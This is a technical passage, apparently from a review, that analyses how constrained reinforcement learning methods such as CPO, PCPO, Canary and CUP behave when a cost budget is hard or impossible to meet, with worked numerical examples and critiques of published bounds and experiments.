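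Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, identify two reasons why multiplier networks oscillate. Generalisation spreads high multipliers from a hazard to nearby safe states, and as the policy changes, the network is trained on different states and loses the penalties it learned for hazards the policy no longer visits. To address this, they calculate a target for each sampled state, equal to the old multiplier plus a multiple of the violation, and train the network to match it. They also add a squared penalty to the policy's objective.

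When the multipliers were mapped around obstacles at different speeds, the original kind of network separated safe from dangerous areas poorly and rated everything as dangerous at high speed. The new kind separated them clearly and placed high multipliers further from the obstacles as speed increased, which fits the longer braking distance. When only the update rule differed, matching a target also gave steadier training than gradient ascent.

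Even the better maps don't divide states into feasible and infeasible. An agent inside an obstacle immediately incurs a cost of 1, and the default tolerance was 0.1, so these states are infeasible at any speed. Yet Zhang and colleagues found lower multipliers inside obstacles at higher speeds, which they attribute to a fast agent leaving sooner. Linear growth would produce this pattern, because after a given number of updates λ(s) is roughly proportional to the violation, which is smaller for an agent that leaves sooner. For infeasible states, then, the map probably shows how large the violation is. The paper's convergence proof does not cover these states, because it assumes that an optimal multiplier function exists.

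### Feasibility and reachability functions

Other methods estimate directly whether a state is safe, without waiting for a multiplier to diverge. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys methods that do this with a value function from control theory. Let h(s) measure the violation in state s, with zero meaning none. The value V(s) is the largest violation along the path from s when the controller acts to minimize it and any disturbance acts to maximize it. A violation is unavoidable from s exactly when V(s) is positive.

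In the braking example, let h be the distance by which the car has passed the obstacle's position. For the car that needs 40 metres to stop, V is 10 if the obstacle is 30 metres away and 0 if it is 50 metres away. Both values are finite, so the designer doesn't need to choose a threshold above which V counts as infinite.

Accurate values take a lot of computation. The classical approach divides the state space into a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Ganai and colleagues put its practical limit at six dimensions. Newer methods train a network to estimate V alongside the policy, and published results go up to 112 dimensions for robots with laser sensors. But the network's estimates may be wrong, and it often learns the value of the current policy, in which case a positive value might again mean only that the policy is undertrained.

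Changes in the values during training can help distinguish the two cases. Yang and colleagues describe the feasible region of a typical safe reinforcement learning policy as small at first and expanding as training proceeds. If a state enters the region late, the policy was slow to learn, while a state still outside after the region stops growing may be infeasible. Remaining outside does not prove that it is.

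Reachability in this form allows no violation, whereas a cost budget allows some. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) connects the two for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It adds the remaining budget to the state, so the same position can be safe with a budget of 5 and unsafe with a budget of 1. The method trains a critic to estimate the lowest achievable future cost, and a state is safe if that cost is within the remaining budget. This is cost-only training applied to every state at once, so it also marks feasible states as infeasible if the critic overestimates the lowest cost.

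When there are several kinds of cost, the method trains a separate critic for each and defines the safe set as the states that are safe for every cost individually. This definition can miss conflicts between budgets. For example, the state in the coin-tossing example would count as safe with two budgets of 0.9.

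## Recovery steps in constrained policy optimization

Primal-dual training carries λ from one update to the next, so λ grows when no policy can meet the budget. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), Achiam and colleagues' method, instead computes its multiplier from scratch at every update. If no policy within reach of the update meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and only lowers the cost. This is appropriate when the agent has exceeded a budget that some policy can meet. If no policy can meet it, CPO can spend all of training on recovery steps.

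### One update, step by step

Ideally, CPO would pick the policy with the highest return among those that meet the budget and lie in the trust region. It can't measure the cost of every candidate, because the agent has only run its current policy π_k. It therefore estimates the cost of a new policy π as

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the states s come from runs of π_k and the actions a from π. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s compared with following π_k. The estimate ignores the fact that a new policy also visits different states, but this error is small when the two policies are close. CPO estimates the return in the same way.

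A policy network may have thousands of parameters, so CPO simplifies the problem further. Let x be the change in the parameters. CPO treats the return and the cost as linear in x. It treats the KL divergence, which measures how far the action probabilities have moved, as quadratic. The problem becomes

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here g is the reward gradient, b the cost gradient, and c the current cost minus the budget. The Fisher information matrix H translates a change in parameters into a change in the policy's behaviour. The solution uses one multiplier, λ, for the budget and another, ν, for the trust region (the paper swaps the two letters):

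x = H⁻¹(g − λb) / ν.

Write q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and w = bᵀH⁻¹b. If the best step for reward alone already meets the linearised budget, λ is 0. Otherwise x lies on both limits at once, which gives

ν = √((q − r²/w) / (2δ − c²/w)) and λ = (r + νc) / w.

Inverting H would be too expensive for a large network, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with an iterative method called conjugate gradients.

A policy with two parameters shows how the step depends on c. Its reward rises equally with both parameters, so g = (1, 1), and its cost rises only with the first, so b = (1, 0). H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, so a step can be at most 0.1 long.

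| Cost minus budget, c | Step x | λ | Linearised change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | (0.071, 0.071) | 0 | +0.141 |
| 0 | (0, 0.1) | 1 | +0.1 |
| 0.05 | (−0.05, 0.087) | 1.6 | +0.037 |
| 0.099 | (−0.099, 0.014) | 8.0 | −0.085 |
| 0.2 | (−0.1, 0) | none | −0.1 |

λ goes to infinity as c approaches 0.1, the largest cost reduction possible in one step. The step stays finite because ν grows in proportion to λ. At c = 0.2 there is no solution, so the last row shows the recovery step instead.

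CPO stores no multiplier between updates, so if the designer loosens the budget, the next update uses the new value of c, and no accumulated multiplier has to shrink first.

Each update ends with a line search. Because the linear and quadratic approximations may be wrong, CPO tries the full step first and then shorter ones, until the estimated cost and the KL divergence are within their limits.

### The worst-case violation

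Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far a single update can overshoot the budget. If the new policy solves the trust-region problem, then

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The extra term covers the change in which states the agent visits.

The guarantee is weak at practical settings. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, as in the CPO experiments, the extra term is about 5,600 times ε_C. Even an ε_C of 0.01 would allow an overshoot of 56, while the budgets in those experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. The agents stayed far closer to their limits than the bound guarantees, and in the two simplest tasks their cost followed the limit almost exactly. The bound also leaves out sampling error and the error of the linear approximation.

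The bound on cost after a constrained policy optimization update doesn't cover recovery steps, because it assumes that the new policy satisfies the estimated constraint. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) derives a corresponding bound for steps chosen only to lower the estimated cost. The new cost is at most the cost before the step, J_C(π_k), plus the same extra term as in the original bound, so in the worst case a recovery step can raise the cost.

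Achiam and colleagues also describe a stricter update that replaces the trust region with a penalty for moving away from the current policy. It keeps every policy within budget, and it always has a solution if the first policy is within budget, because the agent can keep its current policy. They rejected it because its steps are very small when γ is close to 1. It would not help when the budget is unsatisfiable, because no first policy could be within budget.

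### The feasibility test and the recovery step

To find out whether any step in the trust region meets the linearised budget, CPO needs the lowest value of c + bᵀx. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every step in the trust region satisfies

bᵀx ≥ −√(bᵀH⁻¹b) √(xᵀHx) ≥ −√(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b).

The lowest linearised cost, measured from the budget, is therefore

c − √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b).

If this number is positive, no step meets the budget. (The paper's appendix drops the factor ½ from the trust region, so anyone implementing its formulas has to replace δ by 2δ.)

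The recovery step is the step that reaches this lowest value:

x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b.

Substituting it into the trust-region formula gives

½xᵀHx = ½ · (2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · bᵀH⁻¹b = δ.

A recovery step therefore always goes to the edge of the trust region. It has the same length whether the agent is over budget by 0.2 or by 200, and whether the cost is steep or nearly flat, because c doesn't appear in the formula and the size of b cancels out. The reward gradient g doesn't appear in the formula either.

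Achiam and colleagues justify the recovery direction as the limit of the ordinary step when c approaches √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b) from below. The table suggests that this transition is smooth.

The test is reliable only if the estimate of the cost gradient, b, is accurate. If the size of b is overestimated, the square root is too large, and the test can pass even when the budget cannot be met. For the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues found that a common setting for estimating advantages greatly overestimated the size of b and led to unsafe steps. They fixed this by changing a parameter of the advantage estimator.

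### A temporary failure

The recovery step was meant for an agent that has gone over budget because of an approximation error.

Suppose a policy has one parameter θ, a reward of θ and an expected cost of 2 + θ². Let H = 1 and δ = 0.005, so an update can change θ by at most 0.1. If the budget is 2.25, every θ between −0.5 and 0.5 meets it. At θ = 1, the expected cost exceeds the budget by 0.75. The cost gradient b is 2, so one step can lower the linearised cost by only 0.2, and CPO takes a recovery step. After four recovery steps, θ is 0.6, the violation is 0.11 and a step can lower the linearised cost by 0.12. The next update can therefore satisfy the linearised constraint, and the reward influences it again.

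The ratio

c / √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b)

gives a rough idea of how many recovery steps remain. In this example it falls from 3.75 at θ = 1 to 2.4 at θ = 0.8 and 0.9 at θ = 0.6. CPO leaves recovery when the ratio drops to 1.

### Permanent recovery

If the budget is lowered to 1, no θ can meet it. The lowest linearised cost exceeds the budget by 1 + θ² − 0.2|θ|, which is at least 0.99, so every update is a recovery step. Each proposed step moves θ by exactly 0.1 towards zero, where the cost is lowest.

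Near the minimum, a step of fixed length can overshoot. From θ = 0.03 the proposal is −0.07, which raises the cost from 2.0009 to 2.0049. The next proposal is 0.03 again, so without a line search θ would alternate between the two values forever.

A line search that accepts a step only if the cost falls prevents this. Suppose it can shorten the step up to ten times, multiplying it by 0.8 each time. From θ = 0.03 it accepts the third shortened version, which moves θ to −0.021. Five updates later θ is about 0.005, and even the shortest version overshoots, so the policy stops changing.

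In the pseudocode published by Achiam and colleagues, the line search accepts a step only if it satisfies the constraints of the trust-region problem, including the budget. Almost no candidate can pass during recovery, because the agent enters recovery when the budget is out of reach within the trust region. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024), which adapts CPO to costs averaged over time, states that the policy stays unchanged if every candidate fails. Taken literally, this rule would leave the agent stuck at its first recovery step, even when some policy could meet the budget. A working implementation needs a looser rule for recovery, such as accepting any step that lowers the estimated cost. When the budget may be infeasible, it is worth checking which rule the code uses, because the published rule leaves the initial policy unchanged, while the looser rule trains it on cost alone.

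With the looser rule, permanent recovery amounts to training on cost alone. This is a good way to test whether the budget can be met but a poor way to train an agent, because it ignores reward differences between policies with the same cost. The delivery drone, for example, could settle on a two-minute route that isn't the fastest.

An agent that uses recovery steps may not learn its task at all. When no policy can meet the budget, the agent is over budget from the first update. If recovery also starts then, the agent never has the early phase, while λ is still low, in which a primal-dual agent can learn from the reward.

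Sampling noise probably makes the problem worse once the cost has levelled off, because the formula scales the cost gradient to the full length of the trust region even when the gradient is mostly noise. A line search that uses the same samples may not catch the error, because the step also appears to lower the cost on those samples. A hundred such steps in random directions would move the policy about as far as ten steps in one direction, and could erase skills that affect the reward but not the cost.

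If an unsatisfiable budget is only slightly too low, not every update is a recovery step. Suppose the budget in the one-parameter example is 1.995, so that the minimum violation is 0.005. At θ = 0.1 the agent is over budget by 0.015, and the linear approximation predicts that one step can lower the cost by 0.02, although the true minimum is only 0.01 lower. Because the predicted reduction is larger than the violation, CPO treats the budget as reachable and makes an ordinary update. In this example recovery is permanent only if the minimum violation exceeds 0.01. A noisy cost estimate can also make the agent appear to be within budget, so that CPO makes an update that takes the reward into account.

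#### Warning signs

CPO computes no λ during recovery, so users cannot detect infeasibility by watching for a growing multiplier. They can monitor the ratio c / √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b) instead. With a budget of 1, this ratio rises from 10 at θ = 1 to 50 at θ = 0.1 and 167 at θ = 0.03, because the cost gradient shrinks while the violation stays above 1. In real training, noise in b will keep the ratio from growing without bound, so it is more likely to level off well above 1. The share of updates that are recovery steps is also worth recording.

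Neither number proves that the budget is impossible to meet. An agent stuck in the higher valley of the earlier two-valley example would show the same pattern. CPO can also stay over a budget that another method meets. In *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization*, Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that CPO failed to meet its limit on several simulated robot tasks, which they attribute to approximation errors. Their own method met the limits in all five environments they tested.

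### Mixing in the reward gradient

Later methods change what happens during recovery. Agnihotri and colleagues add the reward gradient to the recovery step:

x = −√(2δ) [ t H⁻¹b / √(bᵀH⁻¹b) + (1 − t) H⁻¹g / √(gᵀH⁻¹g) ],

where t lies between 0 and 1. Setting t = 1 gives CPO's step. The minus sign applies to both terms, so any smaller t also moves the policy down the reward gradient.

The paper gives two reasons for recovering with a step down the reward gradient. One is to keep the return close to that of the current policy, but such a step works against that aim. The other is that giving up reward also reduces violations in the paper's environments. That is plausible for a robot that earns more reward by running fast through a restricted area, but it isn't true in general.

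The effect of the mixed step depends on how closely the reward and cost gradients agree, as measured by ρ = r/√(qw). This is 1 if reward and cost rise in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. To first order, the mixed step lowers the cost by t + (1 − t)ρ times as much as CPO's recovery step. With t = 0.75 and ρ = 0, it achieves three-quarters of CPO's cost reduction and lowers the reward by a quarter of what the best possible step could have gained, whereas CPO's step would have left the reward unchanged. Below t = 0.5, the mixed step can even raise the cost if the gradients are sufficiently opposed.

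The experiments don't show whether mixing helps. Agnihotri and colleagues state that t = 1 doesn't give the best performance, but also that t = 0.75 and t = 1 perform best across all tasks. In two tasks where robots collect apples and avoid bombs, their full algorithm earned more average reward than CPO, by 52.5 per cent on Point-Gather and 41.1 per cent on Ant-Gather. But it also optimises the long-run average instead of the discounted total, so the gains can't be attributed to the recovery step.

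If recovery never succeeds, the result again depends on the line search. Under the stated rule, the policy stops changing when no candidate meets the constraints. If the rule requires only a lower cost, every accepted step with t < 1 also pushes the reward down. Suppose the reward in the one-parameter example also depends on a second parameter φ that has no effect on the cost. CPO's recovery doesn't change φ, but the mixed step with t = 0.75 lowers φ by 0.025 at every full update. The mixed step would then train an agent with an unsatisfiable budget to do its task badly, with no benefit in cost.

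### Preserving the reward

Xuan and colleagues use the reward for the opposite purpose, looking for a step that lowers the cost without lowering the estimated return. If such a step can also reach the budget, the agent takes the one with the lowest cost. If reaching the budget requires losing reward, the agent takes the step that reaches it with the smallest loss.

In the two-parameter example with c = 0.05, CPO's ordinary step lowers the cost by exactly 0.05 and gains 0.037 in reward. The reward-preserving step is about (−0.071, 0.071). It lowers the cost by 0.071 and leaves the reward unchanged, so it gives up a possible gain in return for a margin below the budget. With c = 0.08, no step can reach the budget without losing reward, and the smallest loss is 0.02. (Xuan and colleagues measure distances between action probabilities instead of parameters, but the geometry is the same.)

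Their method also enters recovery earlier than CPO. CPO does so only when a single update cannot bring the cost within budget, whereas their method does so whenever the current policy is over budget. It then stays in recovery until the cost falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds, like a thermostat's, keeps the method from switching in and out of recovery too often.

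On the PointCircle task, with a cost limit of 5, the method without its recovery update reached a cost of 15, though it also earned more reward. With the update, it met the limit. This is good evidence that recovery helps when the budget can be met, although the curves average only four runs.

Xuan and colleagues give no rule for when no step in the trust region can meet the budget, since both of their cases assume that some step can. As the set of steps that meet the budget shrinks to a single point, their formula selects the direction that lowers cost fastest. The natural extension of the formula would therefore give CPO's recovery step, and recovery would again be permanent if no policy could meet the budget.

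If recovery ends at a threshold below the budget, that threshold must be achievable too. Suppose the lowest achievable cost is 2, the budget is 2.1 and recovery ends at 1.9. The agent can meet the budget, but once it exceeds the budget, it never leaves recovery because no policy can reach 1.9.

### Recovery in three tiers

Tangri and Calliess limit the probability of a high cost instead of the average. An episode's total cost C may exceed a limit ℓ with probability at most ε. Their method, Canary, replaces this requirement with a stricter one that involves only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost. Cantelli's inequality bounds the chance of a large deviation above the mean for any distribution, and it guarantees the required probability if

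(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)² and μ ≤ ℓ.

For ε = 0.02, the coefficient of σ² is 49, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit.

With two constraints, an update can fail in two ways. Canary first checks whether any step in the trust region brings the linearised mean below ℓ, using CPO's formula for the lowest reachable cost. It then chooses one of three updates:

- If the mean is out of reach, it lowers the mean as far as possible. This is CPO's recovery step.
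- If the mean is within reach but the Cantelli condition isn't, it reduces the violation of the Cantelli condition while keeping the mean within its limit.
- If both are within reach, it maximises reward.

The mean has priority because the Cantelli condition guarantees nothing when μ is above ℓ. This order also determines which constraint to address first when both are violated. CPO's recovery step does not specify this, since Achiam and colleagues define it only for a single constraint.

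The paper has no separate procedure for when recovery never succeeds. If no policy can bring the mean cost below ℓ, Canary behaves like CPO in permanent recovery. If some policy can do so but none can meet the Cantelli condition, the agent eventually keeps its mean cost near or below ℓ and continues to reduce the remaining violation. This failure is milder because one of the two requirements still holds, at least approximately. In both cases the reward has no influence.

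Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with a version of CPO that directly constrains the probability that an episode exceeds ℓ, by counting the episodes that do. The allowed probability was 2 per cent. The figures are averages over the second half of training, from 30 runs per task.

| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 203 |
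| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 0.96 |

Canary met the 2 per cent limit on average in every task but sacrificed considerable reward on the two robot tasks, EcoAnt and PointGoal. CPO exceeded the limit in all three, although Canary's results show that policies within it exist. CPO has few examples to learn from when an event should occur in only one episode in fifty, so its estimates of c and b are noisy.

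On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary run still violated the Cantelli condition in the second half of training. The typical run had a mean cost 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, short of the required seven. Tangri and Calliess describe their settings as feasible, so some policy may have been able to meet the condition that these runs missed. The low returns are consistent with agents spending many updates in recovery, but the averages don't show how often each kind of update occurred. By then the agents were already well within the 2 per cent limit, so meeting it did not require giving up any reward to get closer to seven standard deviations.

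## Projection methods and their behaviour when the target set is empty

CPO's recovery step ignores reward until the budget is within reach of one update. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed PCPO, which has no separate recovery mode. Each update takes a step towards higher reward, then projects the resulting policy onto the nearest point that meets a linear approximation of the budget. This projection has a solution even where CPO's update has none, and when the budget can be met, it quickly brings the policy back within it. If no policy can meet the budget, the same formula can move the policy far from the one with the lowest cost.

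### The update

The reward step ignores the budget and goes to the edge of the trust region:

x_R = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) H⁻¹g.

The projection step then looks for the x that

minimises ½(x − x_R)ᵀL(x − x_R) subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0,

where the matrix L determines how to measure distance. The solution is

x = x_R − max(0, (c + bᵀx_R) / (bᵀL⁻¹b)) L⁻¹b.

(The quantities b and c here are a and b in the paper.) The numerator is the linearised violation after the reward step. If it is negative, the policy is still within budget and the projection does nothing.

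The two-parameter policy used earlier to illustrate CPO has g = (1, 1), b = (1, 0), H equal to the identity and a trust region of radius 0.1. The next table compares the two methods on this policy.

| Cost minus budget, c | CPO's step | PCPO's step | Length of PCPO's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | (0.071, 0.071) | (0.071, 0.071) | 0.1 |
| 0 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.071) | 0.071 |
| 0.05 | (−0.05, 0.087) | (−0.05, 0.071) | 0.087 |
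| 0.099 | (−0.099, 0.014) | (−0.099, 0.071) | 0.122 |
| 0.2 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.2, 0.071) | 0.212 |

At c = 0, CPO gains more reward than PCPO because it uses the whole trust region. At c = 0.2, CPO drops the reward objective and gets only halfway to the budget, while PCPO reaches the linearised budget and keeps its progress in the second parameter. PCPO's step is more than twice as long as the trust region allows, because the trust region limits the reward step but not the projection.

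### L² and KL projection

Setting L to the identity gives the L² projection, which makes the smallest change to the network's parameters. Setting L = H gives the KL projection, which makes the smallest change to the policy's behaviour, measured by KL divergence.

The L² and KL projections differ when some parameters affect behaviour more than others. Suppose b = (1, 1), c = 0.1, and H is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, so the second parameter has more influence. Without the reward step, the L² projection is (−0.05, −0.05) and the KL projection is (−0.08, −0.02). Both lower the linearised cost by 0.1. The KL projection is a longer step, but its KL divergence is 0.004, compared with 0.00625 for the L² projection.

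The choice of projection also affects where training can stop. With the KL projection, a policy on the budget boundary stops changing only when g is a multiple of b, so no small change can raise the reward without raising the cost. With the L² projection, it stops when H⁻¹g is a multiple of b, and a better policy may still lie along the boundary.

In Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues' experiments, the L² version generally stayed closer to the budget, while the KL version improved its reward more steadily. The KL version needs an accurate estimate of H⁻¹b, which is hard to get when H is nearly singular. On one traffic task, the KL version violated the constraint more than TRPO, which ignores constraints. Increasing the conjugate-gradient iterations from 10 to 20 made the estimate more accurate and reduced the violations.

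### Why the projection has a solution

When b is not zero, the condition c + bᵀx ≤ 0 describes a half-space, which is never empty. CPO needs a point in both the half-space and the trust region, and such a point may not exist. Its update becomes infeasible only when c exceeds √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b). The table shows that CPO still has a solution at c = 0.05, so Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues go too far when they write that the update becomes infeasible when the current policy violates the constraint.

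The advantage is real when some policy can meet the budget. In the one-parameter example, with cost 2 + θ² and a budget of 2.25, CPO needed four recovery steps to move θ from 1 to 0.6. Projections alone move θ from 1 to 0.625, then to 0.513, and then to 0.500, where the cost equals the budget.

But a point in the half-space might not correspond to any policy. In the risky-action problem the cost is 2 + 3p, so a budget of 1 requires p ≤ −1/3. That half-line is non-empty, but none of its points is a valid probability. The linear approximation extends the cost curve to values of p that no policy can have, so a solution to the projection problem is not evidence that the budget can be met.

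With several budgets, even the linearised constraints may have no common solution. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest projecting onto each half-space in turn. In the coin-tossing example with budgets of 0.9, let p be the probability of the first action. One budget requires p ≤ 0.45 and the other p ≥ 0.55, so the projections move p back and forth between 0.45 and 0.55. Training then ends with a policy that meets one budget exactly and exceeds the other by 0.2. That is worse than a fair coin, which exceeds each by 0.1, but much better than the primal-dual agent, which switches between always taking one action and always taking the other.

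### What happens near the lowest cost

Suppose a single budget is unsatisfiable, with minimum violation v. If the lowest cost lies inside the parameter space, the gradient b is zero there, while c is still v. Without a reward step, the L² projection has length

c / |b|,

which goes to infinity as the policy approaches the lowest cost. Measured by behaviour, the KL projection has length c / √(bᵀH⁻¹b), which also goes to infinity. Divided by the radius of the trust region, √(2δ), this is the same ratio that signals permanent recovery in CPO. In CPO a ratio of 50 means that the budget is far out of reach. In PCPO it means that the projection is 50 times as long as the trust region allows.

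The one-parameter example shows what these long steps do. The cost is 2 + θ² and the budget is 1, so c = 1 + θ² and b = 2θ. The update is

θ ← θ − (1 + θ²) / (2θ).

This is Newton's method for solving θ² + 1 = 0. Newton's method follows the tangent to a curve to the point where the tangent reaches zero, then repeats from that point. The equation has no real root, so the iterates never converge.

| Update | θ | Cost | Length of the next step |
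|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.56 | 1.04 |
| 2 | −0.29 | 2.09 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 4.46 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 2.22 | 1.31 |
| 5 | −0.84 | 2.71 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 2.03 | 2.97 |
| 7 | −2.80 | 9.82 | 1.58 |

The steps are longest when the policy is closest to the minimum cost. After six updates the cost is within 0.03 of the minimum, and one update later it is higher than at the start. These numbers illustrate the formula and do not come from a training run. The example omits the reward step, which makes no difference because the projection cancels it exactly when there is only one parameter.

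The pattern persists. If θ is written as the cotangent of an angle, each update doubles the angle. For almost every starting point, θ is therefore between −1 and 1 about half the time and beyond ±10, where the cost is above 102, about 6 per cent of the time. The average cost over training grows without bound.

If every policy exceeds the budget by at least v, the values of θ scale with √v and the excess cost scales with v. A budget of 1.99 therefore produces the same pattern of swings with a hundredth of the excess cost. If v is 0, each update halves θ and the policy converges smoothly.

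A policy that chooses between discrete actions can also fail because its cost may approach its minimum only as a parameter goes to infinity. In the risky-action problem with a budget of 1, let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) be the probability of the risky action. Starting from θ = 0, the projection moves θ to −3.3, then to −14.4, and then to about −590,000. At that point p and both gradients are zero in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the agent cannot learn to take the risky action again if the designer later raises the budget to 2.5. The primal-dual agent in the earlier example still took the risky action once in 8,000 tries after 1,000 updates, so it could recover, though slowly.

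In a real network, noise keeps the estimate of b away from zero, which limits the length of the projection. Near the lowest cost, however, the estimate is mostly noise, so the policy takes long steps in nearly random directions.

### What the guarantee covers

For a policy that starts within budget, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues prove the same bound on cost as Achiam and colleagues did for CPO. They also give a bound for a policy that starts over budget, which they describe as new:

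J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2(δ + c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b))) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

Here ε_C is the same quantity as in CPO's bound. The added term, c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b), is the KL divergence of the projection. It goes to infinity as b approaches zero and c does not, so the bound is uninformative for a policy near the lowest achievable cost when no policy can meet the budget.

The bound is loose well before that point. Most of the PCPO experiments used δ = 10⁻⁴ and γ = 0.995, which limits the overshoot to about 560 ε_C for a policy within budget. For a policy over budget by 1, the limit is about 39,800 ε_C when bᵀH⁻¹b = 1 and about 398,000 ε_C when bᵀH⁻¹b = 0.01. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200, so the bound is informative only when ε_C is tiny.

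Its proof also assumes that the violation is small and that a policy exists to project onto. When the budget is unsatisfiable, the violation never falls below v, and the set of policies that meet the estimated constraint may be empty. The algorithm can still compute the closed-form update, but the theorem no longer applies to the result.

The companion bound on lost reward can fail even when the budget is satisfiable. The bound is a similar expression with a factor of γ, so it implies that an update never loses reward in a problem with one decision, where γ can be 0. But in the risky-action problem with a budget of 2.5, a policy with p = 0.2 is over budget by 0.1, and the projection lowers p to 1/6 and the reward by 0.033. The proof reuses an argument for policies within budget, where the combined step cannot lower the linearised reward. That argument does not carry over to policies that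 are over budget, such as the one in the last row of the CPO comparison, where the linearised reward changes by −0.129.

### Whether a line search prevents the blow-up

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues present PCPO's lack of a line search as an advantage, and their pseudocode applies the closed-form update directly. Later software may differ, since *CSPO*, which compares PCPO with other methods in the OmniSafe library, lists 15 backtracking iterations among its PCPO settings. It does not list the rule for accepting a step, and that rule determines what happens when no policy can meet the budget.

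Suppose the line search accepts any step inside the trust region and multiplies rejected steps by 0.8, up to 15 times. It can then shorten a step to 3.5 per cent of its original length, so it can handle projections up to 28 times the trust region's radius. In the one-parameter example with a radius of 0.1, the step from θ = −0.29 shrinks from 1.86 to 0.08, and θ moves to −0.21. Once θ is within about 0.18 of zero, even the shortest step falls outside the trust region, and the policy stops changing. The line search has then prevented the swings and left the cost within about 0.03 of the minimum.

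Shortening the combined step also removes most of what distinguishes PCPO from CPO, because it shortens the reward component by the same factor. If the projection is 20 times as long as the reward step, the reward has about a twentieth of its normal effect, and the policy moves almost exactly in the direction of CPO's recovery step. If the search instead accepts only steps that meet the budget, the policy does not change, as under CPO's published rule.

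Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues also tested CPO with and without its line search, at δ = 0.01. Without the line search, CPO met the constraints slightly sooner, but its reward varied more, especially in the Circle task with a point-mass robot. They expected the difference to matter less at smaller δ. That is plausible for CPO, whose steps shrink with δ, but a long projection in PCPO does not shrink with δ.

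### What the experiments tested

The PCPO experiments used four kinds of task. Gather and Circle came from the CPO paper, and each was run with a point-mass robot and with a four-legged one. In Grid, the agent controls traffic lights that should stay red for at most 7 seconds at a time. In Bottleneck, the agent steers autonomous vehicles through a merge while trying to keep human drivers from moving slowly for more than 10 seconds.

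Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO, TRPO without constraints, a primal-dual method and a fixed penalty weight, averaging each result over five runs. They report results for the last two only on the point-mass robot. They found that PCPO had on average 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15 per cent more reward than earlier methods. At equal reward, it had 66 times fewer violations than CPO on Circle with the point mass, and 15 times fewer on Gather. The primal-dual method's cost fluctuated, particularly on Circle. They attribute this to a multiplier that adjusted too slowly.

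The small trust region, δ = 10⁻⁴ for all methods, probably favoured PCPO. Achiam and colleagues had used 0.01 in their own experiments. The length of a recovery step is proportional to √δ, so CPO's recovery steps were ten times shorter than in those experiments. PCPO's projections are not limited in this way, so the small trust region may explain part of its faster return to the budget.

These experiments test how quickly a method returns to a budget after a bad step or a bad start, but none uses a budget known to be impossible. Grid and Bottleneck come closest, because their budget was zero and PCPO's remaining violation was slightly larger there than on the point-mass tasks. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues attribute this to the complex behaviour and the non-convex constraint set. An unavoidable cost would also explain it, particularly in Bottleneck, where some congestion may be inevitable.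 Training on cost alone would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

Another experiment set the budget to zero and shrank the safe area. The KL version of PCPO met this constraint, which shows that it was satisfiable. CPO needed more recovery steps. The L² version of PCPO had a highly variable cost on Circle and settled on a policy with poor reward on Gather. In a separate experiment with only 500 samples per update, reward and cost fluctuated more, but PCPO still did better than CPO.

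### Projection with a multiplier: CUP

PCPO did much worse in a later comparison. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduced CUP, which keeps the two steps but drops the linear approximation. The table gives the paper's averages over ten runs on simulated robots.

| Task | Cost limit | PCPO cost | CUP cost | PCPO return | CUP return |
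|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 174.80 | 99.11 | 91 | 1,744 |
| Hopper | 83 | 36.63 | 79.98 | 215 | 2,026 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 74.39 | 23.31 | 38 | 33 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 48.66 | 19.91 | 962 | 1,067 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 50.80 | 48.23 | 525 | 769 |

CUP's costs show that all five limits could be met, yet PCPO exceeded four of them. On Ant, it ended 70 per cent over the limit with almost no reward, and someone who saw only that run could easily conclude that the budget was impossible to meet. Yang, Ji and colleagues attribute PCPO's poor results to the linear and quadratic approximations it shares with CPO. PCPO did better in *CSPO*'s comparison, where it stayed within a cost limit of 25 on Ant, Humanoid and Hopper, though its cost averaged 27.1 on the navigation task PointGoal. The two comparisons used different limits and software, so their results are hard to reconcile.

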